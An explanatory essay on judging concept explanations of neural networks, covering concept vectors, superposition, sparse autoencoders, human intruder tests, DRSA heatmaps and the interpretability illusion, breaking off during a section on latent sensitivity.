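# Judging the quality of concept explanations: visual inspection, ground truth and quantitative metrics

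## What is a concept explanation, and what could "good" mean?

A concept explanation describes the inside of a neural network, or the reasons for one of its outputs, using concepts, which are properties such as "stripes", "wheel" or "legal text" that a person can recognise and name. It ties each concept to something inside the network, usually one unit or a weighted combination of units, so that "the network predicted zebra because of the stripes" becomes a checkable statement about particular numbers. Concept explanations appeal partly because people are dissatisfied with heatmaps, a popular way to explain image classifiers by colouring in the pixels that mattered for a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that a heatmap shows where the model attends but not what it recognises there.

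### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, which it computes from the numbers in the layer before. (In an image network a layer runs the same detectors at every position in the picture, so its activations form a block with two spatial axes and one axis for the detectors, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes. Researchers often average over the positions, which leaves one number per detector.)

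Take a toy layer with only three neurons. For every image it produces three numbers, and three numbers are the coordinates of a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. That space is the layer's activation space. Here are four invented images:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Reading along (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Striped shirt | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.8 |
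| Brick wall | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Polka-dot dress | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |

None of the three neurons detects stripes on its own. Neuron 1 is as active for the brick wall as for the striped shirt, neuron 2 is as active for the polka dots as for the zebra, and neuron 3 responds only to the shirt. But if we multiply neuron 1's activation by 0.6 and neuron 2's by 0.8, ignore neuron 3, and add the results, the two striped images score about 5 and the others clearly less. The three weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) form an arrow in activation space, and the sum measures how far each image's point lies along that arrow. An arrow that represents a concept in this way is called a concept vector. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

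*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers the whole field. It defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The toy direction becomes such a function once we choose a cutoff, such as 4.

Real layers differ mainly in size, and the arithmetic is the same. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses a layer of 2,048 detectors in the image classifier Inception V3, so its concept vectors have 2,048 components, too many to picture.

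The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis with decent support. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Some concepts may need a plane or a curved surface instead of a single direction, and some methods allow for that.

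### Why researchers moved from neurons to directions

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found many that stand for one thing. They also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that an optimiser generates to excite this neuron contain distinct cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not responding to some subtle property that all three share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report one in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

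Any one-word label for a neuron like that will be wrong or incomplete, and the possible meanings multiply when such neurons are connected. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation for why training produces this mess is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more concepts (usually called "features" in this literature) than they have neurons. Geometry makes this plausible. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If five evenly spaced directions share the plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a concept with activation 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together, because the network can filter out small readings.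 The tradeoff is much better in high dimensions, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks. Olah and colleagues had already found a possible example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car information over neurons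 that mostly detect dogs.

Superposition is not the only reason a neuron can respond to several features, though. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each determines which word comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Looking for directions would not help here either, because the layer does not preserve the difference between A and B.

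Where superposition does hold, the concept is still present but spread over many neurons, and the task is to find its direction in activation space. This argument led O'Mahony and colleagues, among many others, to move from single neurons to arbitrary vectors in that space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still treat superposition in a network's connection weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than one example at a time.

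### Where the concepts come from

Some methods start with a concept the analyst already has in mind. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) build a concept activation vector for "striped" by running photographs of striped things (30 were enough for some experiments) and random photographs through the network and recording the activations at one layer. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary, and the concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. They then report the share of zebra photographs for which shifting the activations slightly along the vector raises the network's "zebra" score.

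Kim and colleagues noticed that their procedure returns a vector for any set of images, even one chosen at random. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Labelled examples take a lot of work to produce, and a fixed list of concepts leaves out anything the network learned that nobody thought to list. Other methods therefore find directions first and name them afterwards.

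Clustering is the most direct of these. O'Mahony and colleagues take the 100 images that most excite a neuron and group those that lie close together in activation space. After removing outliers and any group with fewer than five images, they average the activations within each group to get a concept vector. Their neuron 35 splits into a direction for apples and a direction for sports scenes. The number of concepts can depend on the distance below which groups merge, which the analyst has to set. For a neuron that responds to underwater pictures, a high threshold yields one concept, while a lower one yields separate concepts for general underwater scenes and scuba divers.

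Matrix factorisation treats the activations as a table with a row for each image position and a column for each neuron. It approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. The first lists k directions, where the analyst chooses k, and the second records how much of each direction every row contains. ICE, a method that Kůr and colleagues use as their worked example, allows no negative numbers in either of the smaller tables, so directions cannot cancel each other out.

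Since 2023 the method with the most attention, at least for language models, has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that someone trains on the activations of the model under study. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a simple version. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of numbers c, one for each learned unit, or latent, with negative values set to zero. Each latent has its own direction, and a decoder multiplies each direction by its number in c and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

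‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant α, which pushes most of them to zero.

An SAE for the toy layer's three neurons might have eight latents. Given the zebra's activations (3, 4, 1), it could output 5 for a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), 1 for a latent with direction (0, 0, 1), and zero for the other six. The decoder adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 1 × (0, 0, 1) to recover (3, 4, 1) exactly. The activations can then be described as "mostly stripes, plus a little of something else", which is much shorter than a description in terms of three ambiguous neurons.

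Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. In the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most closely, one latent responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

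The training formula has a term for accuracy and a term for sparsity, but none for meaning. A person, or now often another language model, names a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts in from the start. In Koh and colleagues' 2020 version, as Kůr and colleagues describe it, each training image has a class label and yes/no concept labels. One part of the model learns to predict the concepts, and another learns to predict the class from those concept predictions alone. This model replaces the opaque model instead of explaining it. Some later designs pass on a vector for each concept, which can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, so the named concepts may not fully account for the class prediction. People usually write the list of concepts by hand or have a language model generate it, though *Concepts from Representations*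 (2026) takes it from a sparse autoencoder.

### Four things "good" can mean

Given a list of directions with names attached, there are at least four separate things one might want from it.

One meaning of "good" is coherence. To measure it, people look at the inputs that score highest for a concept and judge whether they share a single recognisable theme. The model is used only to rank the inputs.

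A concept explanation is faithful if the network uses the concept to arrive at its output. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, give the basic test: if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, switching it off should make the network worse at classifying dogs. The test can miss a real dependence when the network has a second route to the same answer. Kumar and Ahuja hold that simplifying an explanation for human readers inevitably makes it less faithful.

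Recovery compares the explanation with a concept known to be present, either because annotators marked it in the images or because an experimenter built it into artificial data. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still recover few of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

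Finally, an explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task, and that judgment can change with the task. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the example of latents that track a text's language. Someone who wants a model to answer in Italian can strengthen these latents, but it is better to remove them when building a search engine that should match documents across languages.

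Lamsiyah and colleagues make much the same four distinctions and observe that the outcomes can agree, though their definitions do not guarantee it. (Their standard for interpretability is stricter than coherence, because a description must also predict when the latent will be active.) An invented example shows how much the four can differ.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into "gull" and "other bird", and most of the gulls in its training data were photographed over water. Its gull score depends almost entirely on the water. A discovery method returns a direction whose top images all show yellow beaks. The concept is coherent, because everyone who sees these images immediately recognises the yellow beaks. It also does well on recovery, because the direction's readings closely match annotators' labels of which birds have yellow beaks. But removing that direction from the activations hardly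 changes the gull predictions, whereas removing the direction for water ruins them. The explanation is therefore unfaithful as an account of why the network predicts "gull". Whether it is useful depends on the user. It would help a museum curator find every yellow-beaked bird in the archive, but it would not help an engineer find out why the network misses gulls in car parks.

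## Do disentangled concepts look right to people?

When people look at the images that rank highest for a real disentangled concept, they usually see a single theme, as with the yellow beaks in the gull example. The strength of this evidence depends on how many concepts people judged and how hard the question was.

### From 100 images to a concept vector

O'Mahony and colleagues split one neuron into apples and sports scenes. They took 130 random photographs from each class of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, and recorded the activations in a layer near the end of Inception V3. For each neuron they examined, they kept the 100 photographs that activated it most.

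They then clustered these photographs twice. The first round only determines the number of groups. It starts with each photograph in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread, until the next merge would exceed a distance set by the analyst. The second round, k-means clustering, uses that number of centres, one per group. It alternates between assigning each photograph to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the middle of its photographs. Photographs far from their group's centre are then easy to discard. The concept vector is the average of the remaining photographs in a group, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction counts.

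For neuron 35, a merging distance of 15 produced three groups: apples, sports scenes, and three pictures with a net-like pattern. The net group was too small to keep. After outliers were removed, 52 of the 100 photographs remained, so the two remaining concepts describe only about half of the images that activate the neuron most. This is easy to forget when looking at the finished picture.

Neuron 16 gave a single group. It responds to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, and O'Mahony and colleagues consider it a neuron with one meaning. Neuron 1, the underwater neuron, is a borderline case. Its scuba divers merge with its other underwater scenes at a distance of about 17, whereas the apples and sports scenes of neuron 35 merge at about 28. This is a rough sign that the network represents apples and sport as less related than coral and divers. O'Mahony and colleagues take neuron 1 as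 a hint that concepts may blend into one another rather than form separate units.

Most of the neurons analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree. For example, neuron 5 responds to both peacocks and vans, and neuron 27 to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

To check the new vectors, they ranked the photographs again, this time by how far each one lies along a vector. One vector of neuron 35 brought up apples and the other brought up sports scenes, with no mixing. They also had an optimiser generate images for each direction. The neuron itself yields nothing recognisable. The apple direction yields round shapes with the hollow where a stem would sit, and the sports direction yields large green squares that resemble football or baseball pitches. (Judging by the green squares, "playing field" might be a better name than "sports".)

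### What eight people can establish

O'Mahony and colleagues then asked eight people, three of them experts in the field, ten questions. To avoid cherry-picking, they took all the concepts from the first eight neurons and used a random number generator to choose from each concept's top images.

Four of the questions were intruder tests. In each, participants saw four images that rank highly for one concept, plus one image from another concept of the same neuron, and had to pick the one that did not belong. All eight participants found all four intruders.

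Luck cannot explain this. Someone guessing among five images would get all four questions right about once in 625 attempts, and here eight people did. It is harder to tell how far the result carries over to untested concepts. If all 32 answers are independent, the lowest success rate p that still gives a perfect score 5% of the time is 0.91 (from p³² = 0.05), which would be a strong result.

But the eight people's answers are not independent, because they all looked at the same four sets of images. If one person can easily tell apples from a football pitch, so can the other seven. The test therefore provides only four observations about the method, one per concept set. A method that produced an obvious theme just 47% of the time would still pass a test of this size about once in twenty tries (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Testing 40 concepts instead of four would reduce that chance a lot, while recruiting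 80 people instead of eight would hardly change it. The layer has 2,048 neurons from which to draw more concepts.

For four other sets of images, participants said whether a given label fitted. They agreed with the label in 31 of 32 judgments, the reported 97%, and the one exception was an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". This test is lenient, because accepting a reasonable label is much easier than coming up with the same one. Participants wrote their own labels for only two concepts, and O'Mahony and colleagues present those answers as a word cloud, without a rate of agreement.

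### Why the similarity scores add little

The study also compares vectors numerically, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For neuron 35, the images in each group are far more similar to their concept vector than to the neuron's own axis. O'Mahony and colleagues count this in favour of concept vectors, but the result largely follows from how those vectors are constructed.

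This happens because each concept vector is the average of the images it is then compared with. For any set of points, the mean reading is highest along the direction of their average. (The mean reading along a unit vector v is v·x̄, where x̄ is the average point, and this is largest when v points along x̄.) A neuron's axis is one of the other directions, so the mean reading along it must be lower.

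In the toy layer from the previous section, even two images that have nothing in common activate a meaningless vector more strongly on average than any single neuron. The brick wall has activations (4, 0, 2) and the polka-dot dress (0, 4, 1). Their average is (2, 2, 1.5), which becomes roughly (0.62, 0.62, 0.47) when scaled to length 1. Along this "brick-and-dots" vector, the two images have activations of 3.4 and 3.0, an average of 3.2, while no single neuron averages more than 2. The vector also has a higher average cosine similarity with the images, 0.74 compared with at most 0.49 for a neuron.

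The distances between groups have the same weakness. Apples lie closer to other apples than to sports scenes, but the clustering used that same distance to form the groups. A fairer test would compute the vector from half of a group, measure the other half, and repeat this with randomly formed groups for comparison.

The pictures are better evidence than the scores. The clustering used lists of activations and no names, so people might not have seen a theme in the result.

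### One heatmap becomes several

O'Mahony and colleagues average over the positions in a photograph and cluster whole photographs. This suits a neuron whose concepts appear in different photographs, but it is less helpful when one photograph contains several concepts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses that case with disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA). The method splits the heatmap for a prediction into several heatmaps, each meant to cover one reason for the prediction.

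Layer-wise relevance propagation, a standard way to make a heatmap, starts from the network's score for a class and distributes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score is spread over the pixels.

Chormai and colleagues pause this process at an intermediate layer. There they rotate the activation space so that its coordinates fall into K groups, and then rotate it back. The two rotations cancel, so the network's output doesn't change. Between the rotations, each group of coordinates, or subspace, accounts for a separate part of the score. They then trace each part back to the pixels separately, which produces K heatmaps. Under reasonable assumptions about the network, these add up to the original heatmap.

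The share of a subspace depends on two vectors. One is the activation vector a, and the other is a vector c that records how strongly the class score responds to each neuron. If the columns of a matrix Uₖ are the axes of subspace k, then its share of the score is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)·(Uₖᵀc)

In the toy layer, the zebra has a = (3, 4, 1). Suppose c = (1, 0.5, 2). The whole score is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Along the stripes direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a has a component of 5 and c has a component of 1, so stripes account for 5 × 1 = 5 of the 7 points. The directions at right angles to it account for the other 2.

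Chormai and colleagues search for a useful rotation by starting from a random one and adjusting it step by step. Their objective favours subspaces that matter a great deal for at least some images and penalises rotations that leave nearly all the relevance in one subspace. Because the formula includes c, the search ignores directions in which the images differ but which don't affect the class score. O'Mahony and colleagues cluster the activations alone, which doesn't filter out these directions.

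The best-known picture of DRSA's results uses the class "basketball" in VGG16, an older image classifier. A standard heatmap marks everything that counts towards the class in the same red. DRSA with four subspaces produces separate heatmaps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Nearly anyone could name what each one shows without a caption.

Chormai and colleagues chose these photographs by drawing 1,000 random sets of images and displaying the set that scored highest on DRSA's own objective. This is a sensible way to illustrate what the subspaces represent, but it shows a favorable case rather than a typical one.

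The zebra is a second, less tidy example. It ranked first among 50 ImageNet classes on a patch-flipping score, which tracks how the class score changes as patches marked by the separate heatmaps are removed from the image. In the main text, Chormai and colleagues describe its components as the zebra's shape, its texture and its surroundings, but in the supplement they describe four components as the body, the legs, the top part of the body, and other features. The heatmaps clearly differ from one another on either description. But the two descriptions do not match, and a reader cannot tell whether "texture" and "body" are the same component.

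People can more easily agree on a concept's name when the concept is a small visible mark, because anyone can check whether that mark appears in the areas highlighted in red. Chormai and colleagues also applied DRSA with eight subspaces to six species groups of butterfly, using a newer network. One subspace highlights white dots on both monarchs and admirals. Another highlights the orange and black texture of the monarch's wings, and a third highlights yellow surfaces, which ringlets and sulphurs share.

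### Harder questions for the viewer

Intruder tests are older than disentangled concepts. Chang and colleagues used them in 2009 to check whether the topics that software extracts from text make sense to readers. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied the tests to concepts in image classifiers.

The ACE method takes 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into segments at three sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It clusters the segments by their activations in Inception V3, discards the outliers, and treats each remaining cluster as a concept.

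Thirty people each saw sets of six images and picked the odd one out. Fifteen sets came from ACE and fifteen from concepts that people had labelled by hand. On average, participants got 14.9 of the ACE sets right (99%) and 14.6 of the hand-labelled sets (97%). The hand-labelled sets show how well people do when the concept is certainly a human one. But if both kinds of concept score close to 100%, the test cannot distinguish a good method from a better one. Fifteen sets is also a small sample, so even if all fifteen counted as clean passes, the calculation above would give a lower bound of 0.82.

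Participants found concepts harder to name than to recognize. Ghorbani and colleagues first asked them to choose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and 95.6% of the choices were correct. Participants then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

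So people agree that there is a theme more readily than they agree on what it is. Whether they call it "person" or "face" matters, because a photograph of someone's back should activate a detector for people but not one for faces.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested such expectations directly. They showed participants images that strongly activate one unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when an optimiser had generated them, compared with 50% for guessing.

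In a follow-up from the same year, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues covered one of two patches in a photograph and asked participants which patch made more difference to the unit. Generated images raised accuracy only from 60% to 68%, and photographs helped about as much. Participants had learned which images go with a unit, but not much about what in the image was responsible. Both experiments used the network's own units, so they provide little evidence about whether disentangling helps.

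In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues gave people a harder task with discovered concepts. They compared ACE with two methods that represent each concept as a subspace. The older method, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), displays concepts as blocky heatmaps that follow the network's grid. Their own method, HU-MCD, first cuts the images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network for outlining objects.

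Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each represented by its ten most typical samples. They had to match the region to its concept and could pick up to three candidates or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Grobrügge and colleagues compared the descriptions by converting them to word vectors and measuring their similarity. The 41 people who completed the study each answered five matching questions per method, giving 205 answers for each method.

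| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

A single guess succeeds one time in five. (Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below that level, which probably raises the averages a little.)

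ACE scored 99% on its own intruder test but 43% here. The two studies used different networks and classes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but I doubt that explains the whole gap, because the tasks also differ. People can spot an intruder just by noticing that it doesn't fit, but to match a region they have to tell apart five concepts of the same class, and the concepts for a class like police van can look quite alike.

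People recognised half of MCD's concepts, more than for ACE, but matched fewer than a third of the regions. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that the concepts MCD finds within a class are very similar to each other. Each one looks fine alone, but viewers cannot tell them apart. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since people described different MCD concepts in almost the same terms as they described a single one. Every concept in a set can therefore be coherent without the set being disentangled, and an intruder test with distant intruders would not reveal this problem.

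HU-MCD's lead also needs careful interpretation. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute it to the segmentation model, which was trained on outlines that people had annotated. A wheel cut out along its rim is easier to recognise than a blurred square near a wheel, even if the network represents both in the same way. Some of the 70% may therefore be due to how clearly the concepts are shown.

### How recent work checks its splits

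Since 2025, researchers have also split polysemantic detectors, or channels, inside the network itself. These studies lean mostly on example images and automatic scores.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a channel in the classifier ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. If a channel detects the same thing in two classes, much the same channels in the preceding layer should drive it in both, so their method compares the patterns of input from that layer. For clocks and cauliflower, the cosine similarity of the two patterns was 0.47, below their chosen cutoff of 0.5.

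They then replaced the channel with two copies, one for clocks and one for cauliflower, and deleted from each copy the connections that matter mainly for the other concept. A third channel subtracts whatever the two copies now count twice, so the network still gives the same output.

Hesse and colleagues show the image patches that activate each channel most, along with images that an optimiser generated for it. The patches separate cleanly, but some cauliflower is still faintly visible in the generated image for the clock channel, as they point out. For the original channel, they chose six of the top 16 patches, balanced between the two classes, so we cannot judge from the picture how evenly the channel responds to clocks and cauliflower.

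Hesse and colleagues also measured activations across all the channels that met their definition of polysemantic, using images that played no part in the split. The new channel for the class in the image reached 114% of the original activation for one class and 125% for the other. The channel for the absent class was negative, at −9% and −21%. These are good results, but the split had been tuned to maximise this kind of separation on the training images, and class labels stand in for concepts. The results show that one channel now responds to pictures of cauliflowers, but a viewer still has to decide whether the concept is the vegetable, its texture or the plate.

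In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed the need for class labels. They collect the image regions that activate a unit most and cluster them by the contributions from the preceding layer. They then divide the unit's connections among subunits whose activations add up exactly to the unit's own. The number of subunits varies by unit. In DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, they split unit 28 into two and unit 286 into four, and labelled the results by hand.

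Three vision-language models replace human viewers in the comparison with other methods. Each model receives two grids of nine top images, one grid per method, and chooses the more coherent grid. In DINOv2, DUNE's subunits won 67% of these comparisons and the original units won 43%. Semi-NMF, a much older kind of matrix factorisation, won 78%.

DUNE scores highest on another of their measures, the C-Score, which is the average similarity among the 100 images that most activate a unit, measured in the network's own activation space. DUNE scores 65, semi-NMF 51 and the original units 36. The two measures of whether top images belong together therefore rank the methods differently, and Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that such proxy metrics may not fully capture whether a unit represents one concept.

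They also ran two of the checks that the study of neuron 35 lacked. When they split each neuron's connections at random, the subunits did substantially worse on all the coherence measures, so the gain does not come merely from having more units. When they used the centres of activation clusters as directions, much as O'Mahony and colleagues do, the C-Score was higher than DUNE's, but the AI judges did not prefer these directions. Bağcı and colleagues expected the higher C-Score, because the metric measures similarity in the same space where the centres were computed.

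### Why looking works

Although particular tests have weaknesses, a quick look at the top images is very informative, partly because the viewer doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. A fixed list leaves out any concept nobody thought to test, an objection Ghorbani and colleagues also raise.

In Ghorbani and colleagues' basketball example, ACE's most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Few people would have thought to test jerseys, but anyone can recognise them in a picture. They then inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. Grobrügge and colleagues were similarly surprised to find human hands among the concepts for the class "tailed frog".

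Viewers also draw on a very large vocabulary, and they named many kinds of properties without being told which kind to look for. The names in this section include an object (apple), a part (face), a texture (white dots), a shape (curvy), a setting (underwater) and an activity (sport). A fixed list would have to contain all of these, at the right level of detail, to match what a person does in a second or two.

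Odd images also stand out because viewers don't have to decide in advance which features to compare. A football pitch among images of apples, for example, differs in colour, shape and setting. This is why people score near 100% on intruder tests with hardly any instruction, and why a polysemantic neuron is usually obvious from its top images.

But the network may represent what a viewer sees as one theme as several separate concepts. For one class, ACE returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces, all of which a person would call "ocean". Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether the clustering had split one concept into three, and further visual inspection would not have settled the question.

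## What can visual inspection miss?

A viewer who groups wavy, calm and shiny water under "ocean" has at least seen all three. Viewers make worse mistakes when they never see the inputs that would correct them.

### One neuron, three themes

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed sentences to BERT, a language model from 2018, and read the ones that most activated each neuron they examined in its final layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking out a document,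 a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list is coherent, so someone who saw only one would label the neuron with confidence.

Neuron 221 is not unusual. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They call this an interpretability illusion and attribute it mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and sentences with similar content lie close together within each region.

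The ten sentences that lie farthest along a direction in activation space tend to share a theme even if the direction itself has no meaning. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a city probably stand in the same neighbourhood and look alike, perhaps because they all face a harbour. But north doesn't mean "harbour", and in another city the northernmost houses might be farms.

The most worrying number in the study supports this explanation. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, and in 82% of the sets for directions chosen at random. A coherent set of top inputs is the usual evidence that a direction represents a concept, and here arbitrary directions passed that test as often as neurons did. (Korznikov and colleagues later found coherent latents even in partly randomised autoencoders.)

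Some directions do keep a stable meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each of four datasets into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each band. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen in about one in 60 pairs for a single dataset and far less often for all four. But a viewer can't identify these neurons by looking only at the top ten sentences from one dataset.

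Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. O'Mahony and colleagues ranked only ImageNet photographs along their apple and sports vectors, so we don't know which drawings or X-rays would rank highest.

### What weaker activations show

Even within one dataset, the inputs that activate a neuron most are a tiny and unusual sample. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from these inputs. They set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

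| Images included, strongest first | Average share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 31% |
| 25,000 | 77% |

The top 15 images matter almost nine times as much as average ones, but together they account for only about a four-hundredth of what the neuron does. Some of the rest may be noise, because the total counts every small change in either direction. Even so, O'Mahony and colleagues clustered only the top 100 photographs for each neuron, fewer than one in a thousand of those they ran through their network.

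A neuron's theme sometimes changes at lower activations. ResNet-50's neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different types at different strengths, so "bird" would be a sound label for it, but the name of the species in its top images would be too narrow.

Labels become vague for a neuron's lowest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) introduced an algorithm that divides a neuron's activations into several ranges and labels each one separately. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that most neurons had the same labels for their lowest activations, such as "sky or blue". Yet masking the activations in lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest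 ones, which suggests that weak activations are not just background that the network ignores.

A display that includes weaker activations can also mislead if it spaces its examples evenly by strength. Strong activations are rare, so they make up a much larger share of the display than of the data. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a commentary on a later study of SAE latents, suggests showing what share of activations each group of examples represents.

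Ratings of top images have the same limitation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether a label fits the most activating inputs measures only recall, here meaning the share of those inputs that contain the concept. Suppose a neuron responds only to Dalmatians and someone labels it "dog". Every top image shows a dog, so the label gets a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to most dogs.

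Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tried a stricter test. They drew 90 images per neuron from the whole activation range, asked crowd workers which ones contained the concept named in the label, and estimated the correlation between the answers and the neuron's activations. The average correlation for five labelling methods ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. Even at 0.19, a typical label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation (0.19 squared).

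This poor result is partly due to the test. The workers answered wrongly about 13% of the time, which matters a lot when a concept is rare, and one label can't describe a polysemantic neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues expect top inputs to be a better guide to SAE latents than to neurons, because latents more often represent a single concept.

### Inputs that should have activated the latent

A latent can also fail to respond to some instances of a concept. Visual inspection can miss this because a page of activating examples contains only inputs to which the latent responded. If a latent responds to some texts about watermelons but not others, every example on the page will still be about watermelons.

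In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for texts that should activate a latent but don't. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate the latent and asked it to write ten similar ones, without telling it what the latent was supposed to mean. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They applied this method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

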